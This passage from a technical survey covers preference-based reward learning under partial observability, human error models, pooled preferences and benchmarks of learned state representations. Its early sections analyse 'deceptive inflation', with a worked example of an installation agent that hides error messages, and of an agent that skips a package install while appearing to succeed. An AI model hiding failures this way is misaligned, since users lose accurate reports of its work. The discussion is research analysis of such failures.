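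A person whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model chooses "half open" over "broken" 73.1 percent of the time in the first case and 88.1 percent in the second, so comparisons can distinguish the two cases. But a person who errs in one comparison out of ten, however large the difference in value, chooses "half open" 90 percent of the time in both cases, so no number of comparisons can determine the best policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results rely heavily on the exact structure of the errors, and that many other kinds of error do not reveal how much better one outcome is than another.

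Their results also concern a fixed environment. If the drawer in the laboratory cannot come off its rails, no comparison made there constrains the reward for pulling it off. A reward model trained on those comparisons and then used in a house where the drawer can come off would assign this event whatever value its network happened to produce.

### When the person sees only part of what happens

Because people were judging a camera image, they approved the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case, in which the agent sees the full state but the person receives only observations. After seeing observations $o$, the person gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability $B(\tau\mid o)$, called their belief. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the average return under this belief replacing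 the true return.

An ordinary reward-learning program takes no account of the belief. It treats each choice as a judgement of the trajectory that really occurred. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited data the program learns, up to a constant, the return as it looks to the person:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid o(\tau))\,G(\tau')$$

Here $o(\tau)$ is what the person sees of $\tau$. The agent therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the trajectories its policy produces, rather than the true expected return $J$.

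For any trajectory, the overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaging these over a policy's trajectories gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults in a policy $\pi$, relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

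- Deceptive inflation means that the person overestimates the policy more and the policy looks better: $\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- Overjustification means that the person underestimates the policy less but the policy is worse: $\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Deceptive inflation occurs when training favours a policy because the policy gives people false beliefs, even if the agent doesn't intend anything. Overjustification is easier to recognise in people. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the student's next steps.

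Their main theorem compares an optimal policy that does not look optimal with a suboptimal policy that looks optimal. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof needs only the definitions. A policy's apparent return exceeds its true return by $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$, its overestimation minus its underestimation. The second policy looks better than the first but is worse, so this excess must be larger for the second policy, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because the second policy looks better, and less underestimation counts as overjustification because the second policy is worse.

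The theorem classifies failures but doesn't show how often they occur or how large they are. Even a tiny overestimation satisfies the definition. Apparent and true returns agree for every policy when the person knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about the environment, but such a person could judge the policy correctly without watching it.

### An agent that hides error messages

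Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software on a user's computer. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which adds 1 to the user's reward. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds another 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If this hides a failure, it subtracts a further $r$, because the user dislikes not being told.

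The user sees only a log. A successful CUDA installation appears in it whether or not the agent hides failures. If the agent hid a failure, the log shows only the drivers, as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. Let $p$ be the probability that the installation succeeds, and $q$ the probability the user gives to a hidden failure after seeing a log with only the drivers. With $r=1$, stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth $1-5-1=-5$, so the user's expected value for this log is $(1-q)\times1+q\times(-5)=1-6q$.

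The table gives the returns for two cases.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return, $p=0.5$ | Apparent return, $p=0.5$, $q=0.5$ | True return, $p=0.1$ | Apparent return, $p=0.1$, $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try the installation and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to the user. The user overestimates the hiding policy's return by 1.5 on average, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation. More suspicion would help, because a visible failure has a return of $1-5=-4$, and hiding a failure looks better only if $1-6q$ is above −4, which means $q<5/6$. The general threshold is $5/(5+r)$. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated choices, the agents switched policy at the threshold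 given by this formula.

In the second case, CUDA is unlikely to install, and the agent should stop. But the user is so suspicious that stopping looks like a cover-up. The agent therefore engages in overjustification by attempting an installation that will probably fail, with the errors visible, to remove the user's doubt.

Changing how suspicious the user is cannot fix the second case. If the installation has any chance of success, a policy that tries CUDA and hides errors always looks better than stopping, because it leaves the same log as stopping when it fails and a much better one when it succeeds. So when $0 < p < 1/3$, where stopping is actually best, ordinary reward learning never selects the right policy.

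Their other example has no hidden errors. An agent can install NumPy, a package for numerical work, either quietly, with only failures reported, or with a long log that the user would rather not read. If the agent stops without trying, the log is the same as after a quiet success and there is no risk of a visible failure, so stopping always looks better than a quiet attempt. A trusting user therefore trains the agent to skip the installation and get credit for it, while a distrustful user trains it to write the long log. Neither user gets the quiet installation, even when it is the best policy.

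### What a known belief makes it possible to recover

These failures arise partly because the program assumes that the person sees everything. Lang and colleagues also asked what a program could learn if it were given the person's belief $B$ for every possible observation sequence. Inverting the logistic function as before would then give the average return under each belief, not the return of each trajectory. The remaining question is whether these averages determine the individual returns.

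They proved that another return function $\tilde G$ predicts exactly the same choices as the true $G$ if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ meets two conditions. First, $G'$ must average to zero under the person's belief after every observation sequence, so the person's choices give no sign of it. Second, $G'$ must be a sum of rewards for individual states, because every return has this form. They call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons fix the return up to a constant, as they do for a person who sees everything.

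In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent chose to hide errors, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases. Suppose the user gives a probability of one quarter to the case with the hiding instruction. A reward model can then add 30 to the value of success with that instruction and subtract 10 from the value of success without it, and the average stays the same because $0.25\times30-0.75\times10=0$. No comparison would rule out this reward model, even if the program were given the user's exact belief. The ambiguity is dangerous because an agent that optimised the resulting reward would hide its errors.

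The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though one log has two possible explanations. A return is a sum of state rewards, and the same states appear in other trajectories that the user can identify with certainty. Those trajectories determine the value of installing Python and then stopping. The average value of the log with two explanations then determines the value of a quiet success. The value of some unseen events can therefore be recovered, provided that their parts also appear in trajectories the user can identify.

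Lang and colleagues ran a small test of both kinds of program with a synthetic labeller, using four versions of the two examples. The program that did not account for the labeller's belief never found the best policy, while the program given that belief found it in three versions. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not determine the return in that version. They also showed that knowing the belief does not guarantee an improvement when ambiguity remains, by constructing a case in which a return function consistent with all the choices leads to a worse policy than optimising appearances would.

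In practice, a designer would have to estimate the person's belief. If the ambiguity contains only zero and the error in the assumed belief is sufficiently small, the resulting error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the error in the belief. But the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and a person gives the first a probability of 0.9 after one log and 0.1 after another. The apparent difference between the logs is then 0.8 times the true difference between the outcomes. A designer who assumes 0.91 and 0.1 underestimates the true difference by about 1 percent. If the person's probabilities are instead 0.51 and 0.49, an equally large error, assuming 0.52 and 0.49, leads the designer to underestimate the difference by a third. The guarantee is weakest when the person learns little from the observations, which is also when modelling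 the belief matters most.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people's beliefs differ, and that nobody forms a belief about the entire state of a complex environment. They suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that affect their reward. A designer would then have to know what those features are, which is part of what the comparisons were meant to help them learn.

### When the learner has to estimate the state

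A learner may also be unable to observe the state directly. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that receives noisy observations and uses a learned model of the environment to compute its own belief about the current state. It then fits a reward to people's comparisons, using features averaged over this belief. Errors in the learned model therefore cause errors in both the belief and the features.

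Errors in the belief could build up, because each new belief is calculated from the previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci give a condition under which they don't. It depends on two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $\kappa_P$, is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states that follow the same action in two different states. The second, $\kappa_\Phi$, is the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations in two different states. If

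$$\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$$

then the expected belief error after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,L\left(\delta_\Phi+\frac{3-2\kappa_\Phi}{2}\,\delta_P\right)$$

Here $\delta_P$ and $\delta_\Phi$ are the errors in the learned parameters for transitions and observations, and $L$ bounds the size of the model's features. The belief error is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two beliefs. With $\kappa_P=0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the first factor never exceeds 2. If $L$ is 1 and both parameter errors are 0.01, the expected belief error stays below 0.04, however long the attempt lasts.

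A drawer doesn't satisfy this condition unless the observations carry almost no information. If the robot does nothing, an open drawer stays open and a closed one stays closed, so the overlap $\kappa_P$ is close to zero. The more clearly observations separate the states, the more the transitions have to overlap, and with perfectly clear observations $\kappa_P$ would have to exceed 0.75. The proof therefore doesn't cover many ordinary tasks in which objects stay where someone puts them, though a clear camera image would presumably still keep the robot's belief about the drawer accurate.

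Zolnouri and Cayci divide the resulting error in the reward into three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people answer more of them. The second comes from error in the learned model and remains however many comparisons people answer. The third comes from a regulariser that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons give little information about some features. A designer whose model of the environment is poor may therefore gain more from improving it than from collecting more comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci also analyse a procedure for learning the model from observations and actions, but their guarantee requires a starting estimate that is already close to the truth.

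The proofs assume finitely many states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that people choose as if their beliefs came from a perfect model of the environment. The user in the CUDA example, whose suspicion may be too high or too low, doesn't fit this assumption. The bounds therefore cover only the learner's error, and the person's errors that Lang and colleagues describe would add to it.

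### When the pattern of human error is unknown

All the positive results so far assume a known rule connecting what people want to what they choose. It would be better to learn this rule from their behaviour along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both.

A person can be described as a pair of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi=p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, we can define a planner that produces that policy from that reward, so the observed behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

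At least three explanations fit any behaviour perfectly. The person may want nothing and act from habit. They may be perfectly rational and want to do what they do at each moment. Or they may want to avoid everything they do and fail every time. Any sensible explanation $(p,R)$, with planner $p$ and reward $R$, also has an opposite that fits equally well, in which the person wants $-R$ and has a planner that reverses every goal.

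The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. It is often written with a constant $\beta$ that multiplies the difference in returns and sets how reliably the person chooses the better trajectory. Changing the sign of both $\beta$ and $G$ leaves every probability the same. Researchers take $\beta$ to be positive, and so assume that people choose what they want more often than what they don't. This is surely true of most comparisons, but the comparisons can't establish it. Watching the person in more environments can resolve some other ambiguities in reward learning, but it can't resolve this one.

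Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of the policy. The three odd explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the shortest available. The opposite of the sensible explanation is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

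The sensible explanation is probably longer than the odd ones, because it must specify the size of every human bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, but even without it, the opposite reward is enough to show that simplicity can't single out the sensible explanation. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

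Other researchers accept the theorem and add assumptions. Some specify a few biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and infer their strength along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call one early attempt promising. It starts with a planner close to the Bradley–Terry kind and adjusts it to fit a person with systematic biases. Another approach is to treat biases as sensible uses of limited mental effort, at least in the surroundings in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals.

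Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let a machine learn the rest.

For comparisons, such assumptions can be modest. A designer might include some pairs with an obvious answer, such as an opened drawer versus a smashed one, and use them to estimate how often people choose wrongly. This assumes that people want the obvious answer in those pairs and make similar errors in harder ones.

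### When several people share one reward model

Reward models usually learn from many people's answers, with no record of who gave which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. Here the reward model lacks information that the raters have, such as their own income, whereas the CUDA user lacks information that the agent has.

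Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that for these users, who make up 80 percent of the total, general advice is worth 1 and advice about the grant 0. For the other 20 percent, general advice is worth 0 and advice about the grant 10. On average, advice about the grant is worth 2 and general advice 0.8. But users choose general advice 80 percent of the time, so the reward model scores it higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

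Assuming that people make Bradley–Terry errors hardly helps. High-income users would then choose general advice 73.1 percent of the time, and low-income users almost never would. Overall, general advice would still be chosen in about 58 percent of comparisons. A low-income student's answer counts only once, however much that student needs the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two options, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks them by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the options in the set. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a small penalty on large rewards, and a model that can give each option any value. The result holds because training raises or lowers an option's score until its predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from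 the effect of the penalty.

The Borda count can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose five people judge three ways of opening a drawer: a fast pull, a gentle pull, and a gentle pull followed by a pointless pause. Three people rank them in that order. The other two rank the gentle pull first, the gentle pull with a pause second, and the fast pull last.

| Option | Wins against the other two | Average |
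|---|---|---|
| fast pull | 60%, 60% | 60% |
| gentle pull | 40%, 100% | 70% |
| gentle pull with a pause | 40%, 0% | 20% |

The reward model scores the gentle pull highest, although three of the five people prefer the fast one. If the designer had left out the clip of the pull with a pause, the model would have scored the fast pull highest. The result therefore depends on which clips the designer includes, even when people's preferences stay the same.

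Raters also have a reason to lie. If two of the people who like the fast pull claim to prefer the pause to the plain gentle pull, the gentle pull's average falls to 50 percent and the fast pull wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results about voting to show that this incentive is a general problem for reward models trained on pooled answers.

A reward model can still rank options correctly despite some kinds of hidden context. If people share one reward and each judgement contains independent random error of the same size, a better option always has a higher Borda count, so the model ranks it higher, even if the errors don't follow the logistic formula. But the model may get the differences in reward between options wrong, and an agent needs these to choose between, for example, opening a drawer halfway with certainty and making a risky attempt to open it fully.

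Another option is to ask people for numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting these by least squares recovers the average value of each option, which would favour advice about the grant in the Pell Grant example. However, this method requires everyone to use the same scale, and researchers use comparisons partly because people find it hard to give consistent numbers.

Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, keeps the comparisons but has the reward model output a range of possible values for each option instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as the rater's income or instructions, affects the answers. The agent can then avoid options with a wide range, which is sensible if some raters consider an answer dangerous. It would be a mistake for the Pell Grant, where the range is wide because the advice matters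 a great deal to a minority. The designer therefore still has to find out why people disagree before deciding what the agent should do.

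## Experiments that test learned representations

The proofs about encoders assume that networks fit their data perfectly and that the data cover every state. Experiments need neither assumption, but each measures something narrower: whether a representation contains a particular fact, whether irrelevant changes in the observations displace other information, whether an agent learns faster with the representation, or whether it works for a reward chosen later. An encoder can do well on one measure and badly on another.

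### Reading variables out of a frozen encoder

An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, and each game's programmers stored values such as the ball's position and the score in particular bytes. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated copies of the code to find about 300 of these variables in 22 games. Every frame therefore comes with correct labels, unlike a camera image of a real object such as a drawer.

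Anand and colleagues tested their encoder with a method called probing. They trained the encoder on frames without labels or rewards, froze it, and then trained a separate linear classifier for each variable. Each classifier received the encoder's 256 numbers and picked the variable's value from 256 possibilities. They trained the classifiers on 35,000 frames and tested them on 10,000 others. The F1 score combines how often a classifier is right when it predicts a value with the share of that value's occurrences it finds, and a perfect score is 1. They dropped variables that hardly ever changed, because always guessing the same value would score well on them.

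| Encoder | All variables | Small objects | Player's character | Scores, clocks, lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| prediction of the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Contrastive Predictive Coding | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
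| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| network trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

ST-DIM, the contrastive method that Anand and colleagues proposed, matches small patches of consecutive frames as well as whole frames. The figures are for frames from agents that acted at random, but frames from a trained agent gave a similar pattern.

The untrained network is the most useful baseline because its random weights preserve much of the image, and it scores 0.44 without any learning. ST-DIM scored 0.24 higher than this and the autoencoder 0.04 lower. All the reward-free encoders did poorly on small objects such as balls and missiles. The autoencoder did no better on them than random weights, as expected, since its loss counts pixels and small objects cover few of them. Matching patches, as ST-DIM does, helps because a ball takes up more of a patch than of a frame. Even the network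 trained on the labels reached only 0.66, so some of the difficulty comes from the network or the linear classifier rather than the training task.

A high score doesn't mean that an agent could play the game. The overall score averages over kinds of variable, and Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, has four: the bat, the ball, the score display and the bricks. An encoder that represented everything else perfectly but the ball not at all would get about 0.75, and Contrastive Predictive Coding got 0.74. The labels for the ball also give only its horizontal and vertical position, not the direction it is moving in, which a player needs to know.

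Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, measured how agents' scores relate to the information that can be read from their representations, using one simulated task, swinging up a pole attached to a cart. During training, they repeatedly checked how accurately a small network could recover the true state from the encoder's output. The error had a correlation of −0.625 with the agent's score, which corresponds to about 39 percent of the variation in scores. Part of this correlation may arise only because encoders and policies both tend to improve during training. Scores had a weaker correlation, 0.435, with how different the representations of two states were, a measure close to the one Jajoo and colleagues monitor for signs of collapse.

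### A clock that crowds out the boxers

In the Atari game Boxing, a clock on the screen counts down the round. Nothing the player does affects it, so it is exogenous noise in the sense used here, although a very orderly kind. Anand and colleagues broke down the Boxing scores by variable:

| Variable | Variational autoencoder | Next-frame pixels | Contrastive Predictive Coding | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
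| clock | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| player, horizontal | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| player, vertical | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| opponent, horizontal | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| opponent, vertical | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

Contrastive Predictive Coding trains the encoder to identify which frame follows which, and the on-screen clock is enough for that. Once the encoder represents the clock, also representing the boxers hardly lowers the loss. Pixel prediction had the opposite bias. The encoder represented the boxers because they cover many more pixels than the clock.

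ST-DIM kept both the clock and the player's position, and a control experiment indicates that this was because it matches patches. When Anand and colleagues removed the patches and matched only whole frames, the clock still scored 0.81, but the scores for the player's position fell to 0.13 and 0.14. Most patches don't contain the clock, so the network has to use other features to match them.

This fits Misra and colleagues' results with moving diamonds. Pixel losses are sensitive to how much of the image a distraction fills, while contrastive losses are sensitive to how well it distinguishes one moment from another. A busy road behind the drawer is large and never looks quite the same twice, so it would probably interfere with both. Methods that predict actions should be less affected, but the Atari comparison didn't include any.

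### Learning speed

Probing needs no reward, and its results are weak evidence of how fast an agent learns. To measure learning speed, Li and colleagues trained agents on six tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which agents control simulated bodies and the maximum return is 1,000. Each agent had only 100,000 steps. For every batch of data, the agent first updated its networks using the reward, then updated the encoder again using an extra loss that needed no labels. Li and colleagues compared 19 such losses, including some combinations, and ran each agent ten times.

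All 19 agents received images randomly cropped from 100 by 100 pixels to 84 by 84, so the right control is an agent with the same crop and no extra loss. Li and colleagues also tested RAD and DrQ, two methods that rely on augmentation alone. RAD mostly places the image at random positions in a larger frame. DrQ shifts the image slightly and averages the agent's estimate of the return over two altered copies.

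The relative score in the table is the number of standard deviations a method was above or below the average of all methods on each task, summed over the six tasks.

| Agent | Cheetah, run | Reacher, easy | Walker, walk | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no augmentation, no extra loss | 121 | 205 | 100 | −8.9 |
| crop only (the control) | 172 | 654 | 422 | 1.0 |
| crop + predicting the next representation | 0.7 | 365 | 113 | −6.2 |
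| crop + reconstruction | 292 | 481 | 403 | 0.6 |
| crop + contrast between altered copies (CURL) | 215 | 570 | 443 | 1.1 |
| crop + predicting the action | 172 | 578 | 485 | 2.3 |
| crop + DINO, the best single loss | 198 | 686 | 415 | 4.0 |
| RAD | 388 | 509 | 522 | 5.3 |
| DrQ | 360 | 714 | 524 | 6.0 |

Eleven of the 19 losses did no better than the control. The other eight did better, but three of them trained the encoder partly to predict the reward, so they are not reward-free. None of the 19 matched RAD or DrQ, and Li and colleagues concluded that extra losses bring no meaningful improvement over well-designed augmentation.

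That conclusion is slightly too strong for single losses, because comparing CURL with DrQ changes both the loss and the augmentation. When DrQ used the same crop as the others, its score fell from 6.0 to 3.9, about level with DINO. The choice of augmentation therefore mattered about as much as the best extra loss, which does not mean the loss had no effect. An automatic search for the best mixture of six losses and the best cropping strength supports their view better. The search used scores on the same six tasks as the test, which should inflate the result, yet the mixture reached only 5.5.

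Rakelly and colleagues proved that forward prediction keeps what an agent needs, while action prediction may not. Their proof concerns an encoder that maximises information, so it is consistent with the poor results from predicting the next representation if the encoder collapsed and kept no information. Collapse would explain a return of 0.7 on a task where an agent without any augmentation gets 121. The lowest score, −12.5, came from SimSiam, which uses neither negative examples nor a slowly updated target network.

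On seven Atari games, many of these results reversed. Adding augmentation to the basic agent lowered its relative score from 2.1 to −2.2, and reconstruction, which had scored below the control in the simulated bodies, had the best score at 4.8. Results vary a lot between runs (on Frostbite the basic agent averaged 873 with a standard deviation of 835), so the exact order means little. Still, a designer who relied on only one of the two benchmarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

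Later work found cases where such losses do help. According to Jajoo and colleagues, Fujimoto and colleagues reported in 2025 that losses for predicting dynamics improved an agent learning a single task. A larger difference between the studies is where their data come from. Li and colleagues applied the extra loss to the same 100,000 steps from which their agents learned the task, so the encoder had no additional experience to learn from. Bagatella and colleagues pre-trained their policies on a separate dataset without rewards, and these policies learned faster than agents starting from scratch. They also caught up with agents trained for the task, although the tests used the tasks on which the pre-trained policies had started furthest behind.

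Jeen found no such benefit. None of his zero-shot agents consistently improved on its starting performance after 250,000 further steps in the environment. Bagatella and colleagues worked from camera images and kept mixing recorded data into the new experience, but it is unclear whether either choice explains the different results.

### Reuse for rewards chosen later

Zero-shot methods depend most directly on the representation, because they build each new reward from the representation's components. Jajoo and colleagues tested four sets of features on 16 tasks, four for each of four simulated bodies, using data from an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states. Their published returns average 170 for the features of an untrained network, 576 for forward-backward representations, 580 for the related method PSM, and 586 for regularised latent dynamics prediction.

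The low figure for untrained features contrasts with the Atari probing results, where random weights performed fairly well. A simulated walker's state is only a few dozen numbers, so the 512 outputs of an untrained network probably still identify it. The figure is presumably low because an agent can't easily build rewards and long-run predictions from those outputs.

The other three averages are too close to tell apart, but the methods differ widely on some tasks. When the task was to make the walker flip, forward-backward representations scored 977 and regularised latent dynamics prediction scored 493. When the task was to send a point to the bottom right corner of a maze, forward-backward representations averaged 273 with a standard deviation of 275 over four runs, so some runs must have failed almost completely.

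Bagatella and colleagues ran the largest comparison, covering eight methods on 65 tasks, with the same network design and a similar amount of tuning for each method. They tested every environment twice, once with the state as input and once with camera images. The first two columns show returns out of 1,000 on the same four bodies. The last two show the percentage of goals reached in OGBench, a benchmark of mazes, cubes and puzzles with narrower data.

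| Method | Bodies, state | Bodies, images | OGBench, state | OGBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward-backward | 648 | 456 | 39.0 | 39.9 |
| regularised latent dynamics prediction | 610 | 526 | 27.1 | 39.1 |
| one-step self-prediction (BYOL) | 619 | 514 | 26.4 | 40.3 |
| multi-step self-prediction (BYOL-γ) | 645 | 582 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38.0 | 41.3 |

The clearest result, in the first two columns, is that replacing the state with images reduced the return of forward-backward representations by 30 percent and that of TD-JEPA by only 5 percent. All four self-predictive methods outperformed forward-backward representations when learning from images, but only TD-JEPA did so from the state, and narrowly. Learning features by self-prediction therefore seems to help mainly when the agent must infer the state from observations such as images.

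OGBench averages mix near-perfect scores with near-zero ones. Using image inputs, TD-JEPA steered a four-legged robot through a medium-sized maze 97 percent of the time, but it succeeded in only 3 percent of attempts to handle two cubes and 2.4 percent of attempts to solve a three-by-three puzzle. None of the eight methods did much better on those two tasks.

The comparison also casts doubt on the claim that regularised latent dynamics prediction holds up better when the data are narrow. Jajoo and colleagues found that it beat every rival on five of six tasks with narrow data. But in OGBench with state inputs, it reached 27 percent of goals, against 39 percent for forward-backward representations. The six tasks are a weaker test of reuse than reaching new goals, because methods were tested with the reward that came with the dataset, and doing well on that reward mostly requires staying close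 to good recorded behaviour.

Tuning can matter more than any of these choices. Bagatella and colleagues report that regularised latent dynamics prediction with image inputs scored 2.4 times as high in their experiments as in previously published results. On the simulated bodies, the best of their eight methods scored only 2.1 times as high as the worst. Rankings of these methods that rely on figures from different laboratories are therefore unreliable.

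Performance also depends on the amount of data. Jeen's cautious versions of forward-backward representations, designed for missing actions, outperformed the standard version by a larger margin on smaller datasets.

In the hardest test so far, an agent controlled a simulated human body on 45 tasks, observing 358 numbers and setting 69. Jajoo and colleagues compared several pre-trained representations, including their own, with one that the agent learned together with its policies while practising. Their representation was competitive with the other pre-trained ones overall, and it beat the jointly learned one on some tasks, such as raising the arms or lying on the ground. All the pre-trained representations did worse than the jointly learned one on crawling and rotating.

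### When the reward is outside the span

The span of a set of features is the set of rewards that a weighted sum of them can express exactly. Other rewards have to be approximated, usually by least-squares regression. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, worked out what this can cost. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the approximation, and $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$ the best policies for each. Then

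$$J_r(\pi_r)-J_r(\pi_{\hat r})\;\le\;\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1\cdot\lVert\Delta r\rVert_\infty$$

Here $\lVert\Delta r\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the reward of any state, and $\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1$ is the sum over all states of the absolute difference in how often the two policies visit each state, with later visits discounted. The proof uses only that $\pi_{\hat r}$ is at least as good as $\pi_r$ under $\hat r$.

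The three-state drawer world illustrates both factors. Its features are (1,0) for a hand away from the drawer, (1,1) for a hand on the handle and (0,1) for an open drawer. When "away" and "open" are worth 1 and the handle is worth −1, regression gives $z=(0,0)$, which predicts a reward of 0 everywhere. The error is then 1 in every state, and the agent, having no preference, may hold the handle forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, it makes 10 discounted visits to the handle, while the best policy makes 10 to the open drawer, so the total difference in visits is 20. The bound on the loss is also 20, which equals the actual loss because the return falls from 10 to −10. When only the open drawer has value, the regression is wrong by a third in every state, but the agent still chooses the right policy, so the visits do not differ and the loss is zero.

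An agent can therefore do well with a badly approximated reward if the approximation leads it to the same states. Regression doesn't account for this, and it fits common states at the expense of rare ones. Suppose the owner values an open drawer at 1, a hand clear of the drawer at 0.2 and a hand on the handle at 0. With equal numbers of examples, regression ranks the open drawer highest. With 50 examples of the hand clear of the drawer, 49 of the hand on the handle and one of the open drawer, it predicts about 0.18 for the clear hand, 0.02 for the hand on the handle and −0.15 for the open drawer, ranking the open drawer last.

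Tu and colleagues start from the regression's answer $\hat z$ and adjust it. They divide the labelled states at a threshold into a high-reward group $G$ and a low-reward group $N$, and lower

$$\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\phi(s)\cdot z}+\log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\phi(s)\cdot z}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)\cdot z-\phi(s)\cdot\hat z)^2\big]$$

The first term raises the lowest predictions in the high group, the second lowers the highest predictions in the low group, and the third keeps the predictions near those of the regression. In the drawer world where regression gave $z=(0,0)$, the first two terms push $z$ towards $(-1,-1)$, which predicts −1 for "away" and "open" and −2 for the handle. These values are wrong because the two features cannot express the reward, but their order is right, and an agent with this $z$ lets go of the handle.

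The method changes only $z$, so any improvement comes from policies the agent already had and is a lower bound on the performance lost to regression. In one maze, it raised TD-JEPA's success rate from 63 to 83 percent and that of forward-backward representations from 78 to 89 percent. It also improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control suite and 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated human body, all with dense rewards. In a larger maze, however, it lowered the success rate of forward-backward representations from 52 to 46 percent. Tu and colleagues say they observed the link between the ranking of rewards and the states a policy visits but did not prove it. The best $\lambda$ depends on whether the reward is dense or sparse, so the designer has one more parameter to set.

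### On a physical robot

Nearly all of these results come from simulators. Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with two cameras and a small robot arm that had to move its suction cup close to a cube. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step on which the cup was near enough and −0.001 otherwise. After each attempt, the arm picked up the cube and dropped it to randomize its position, so training could continue without a person.

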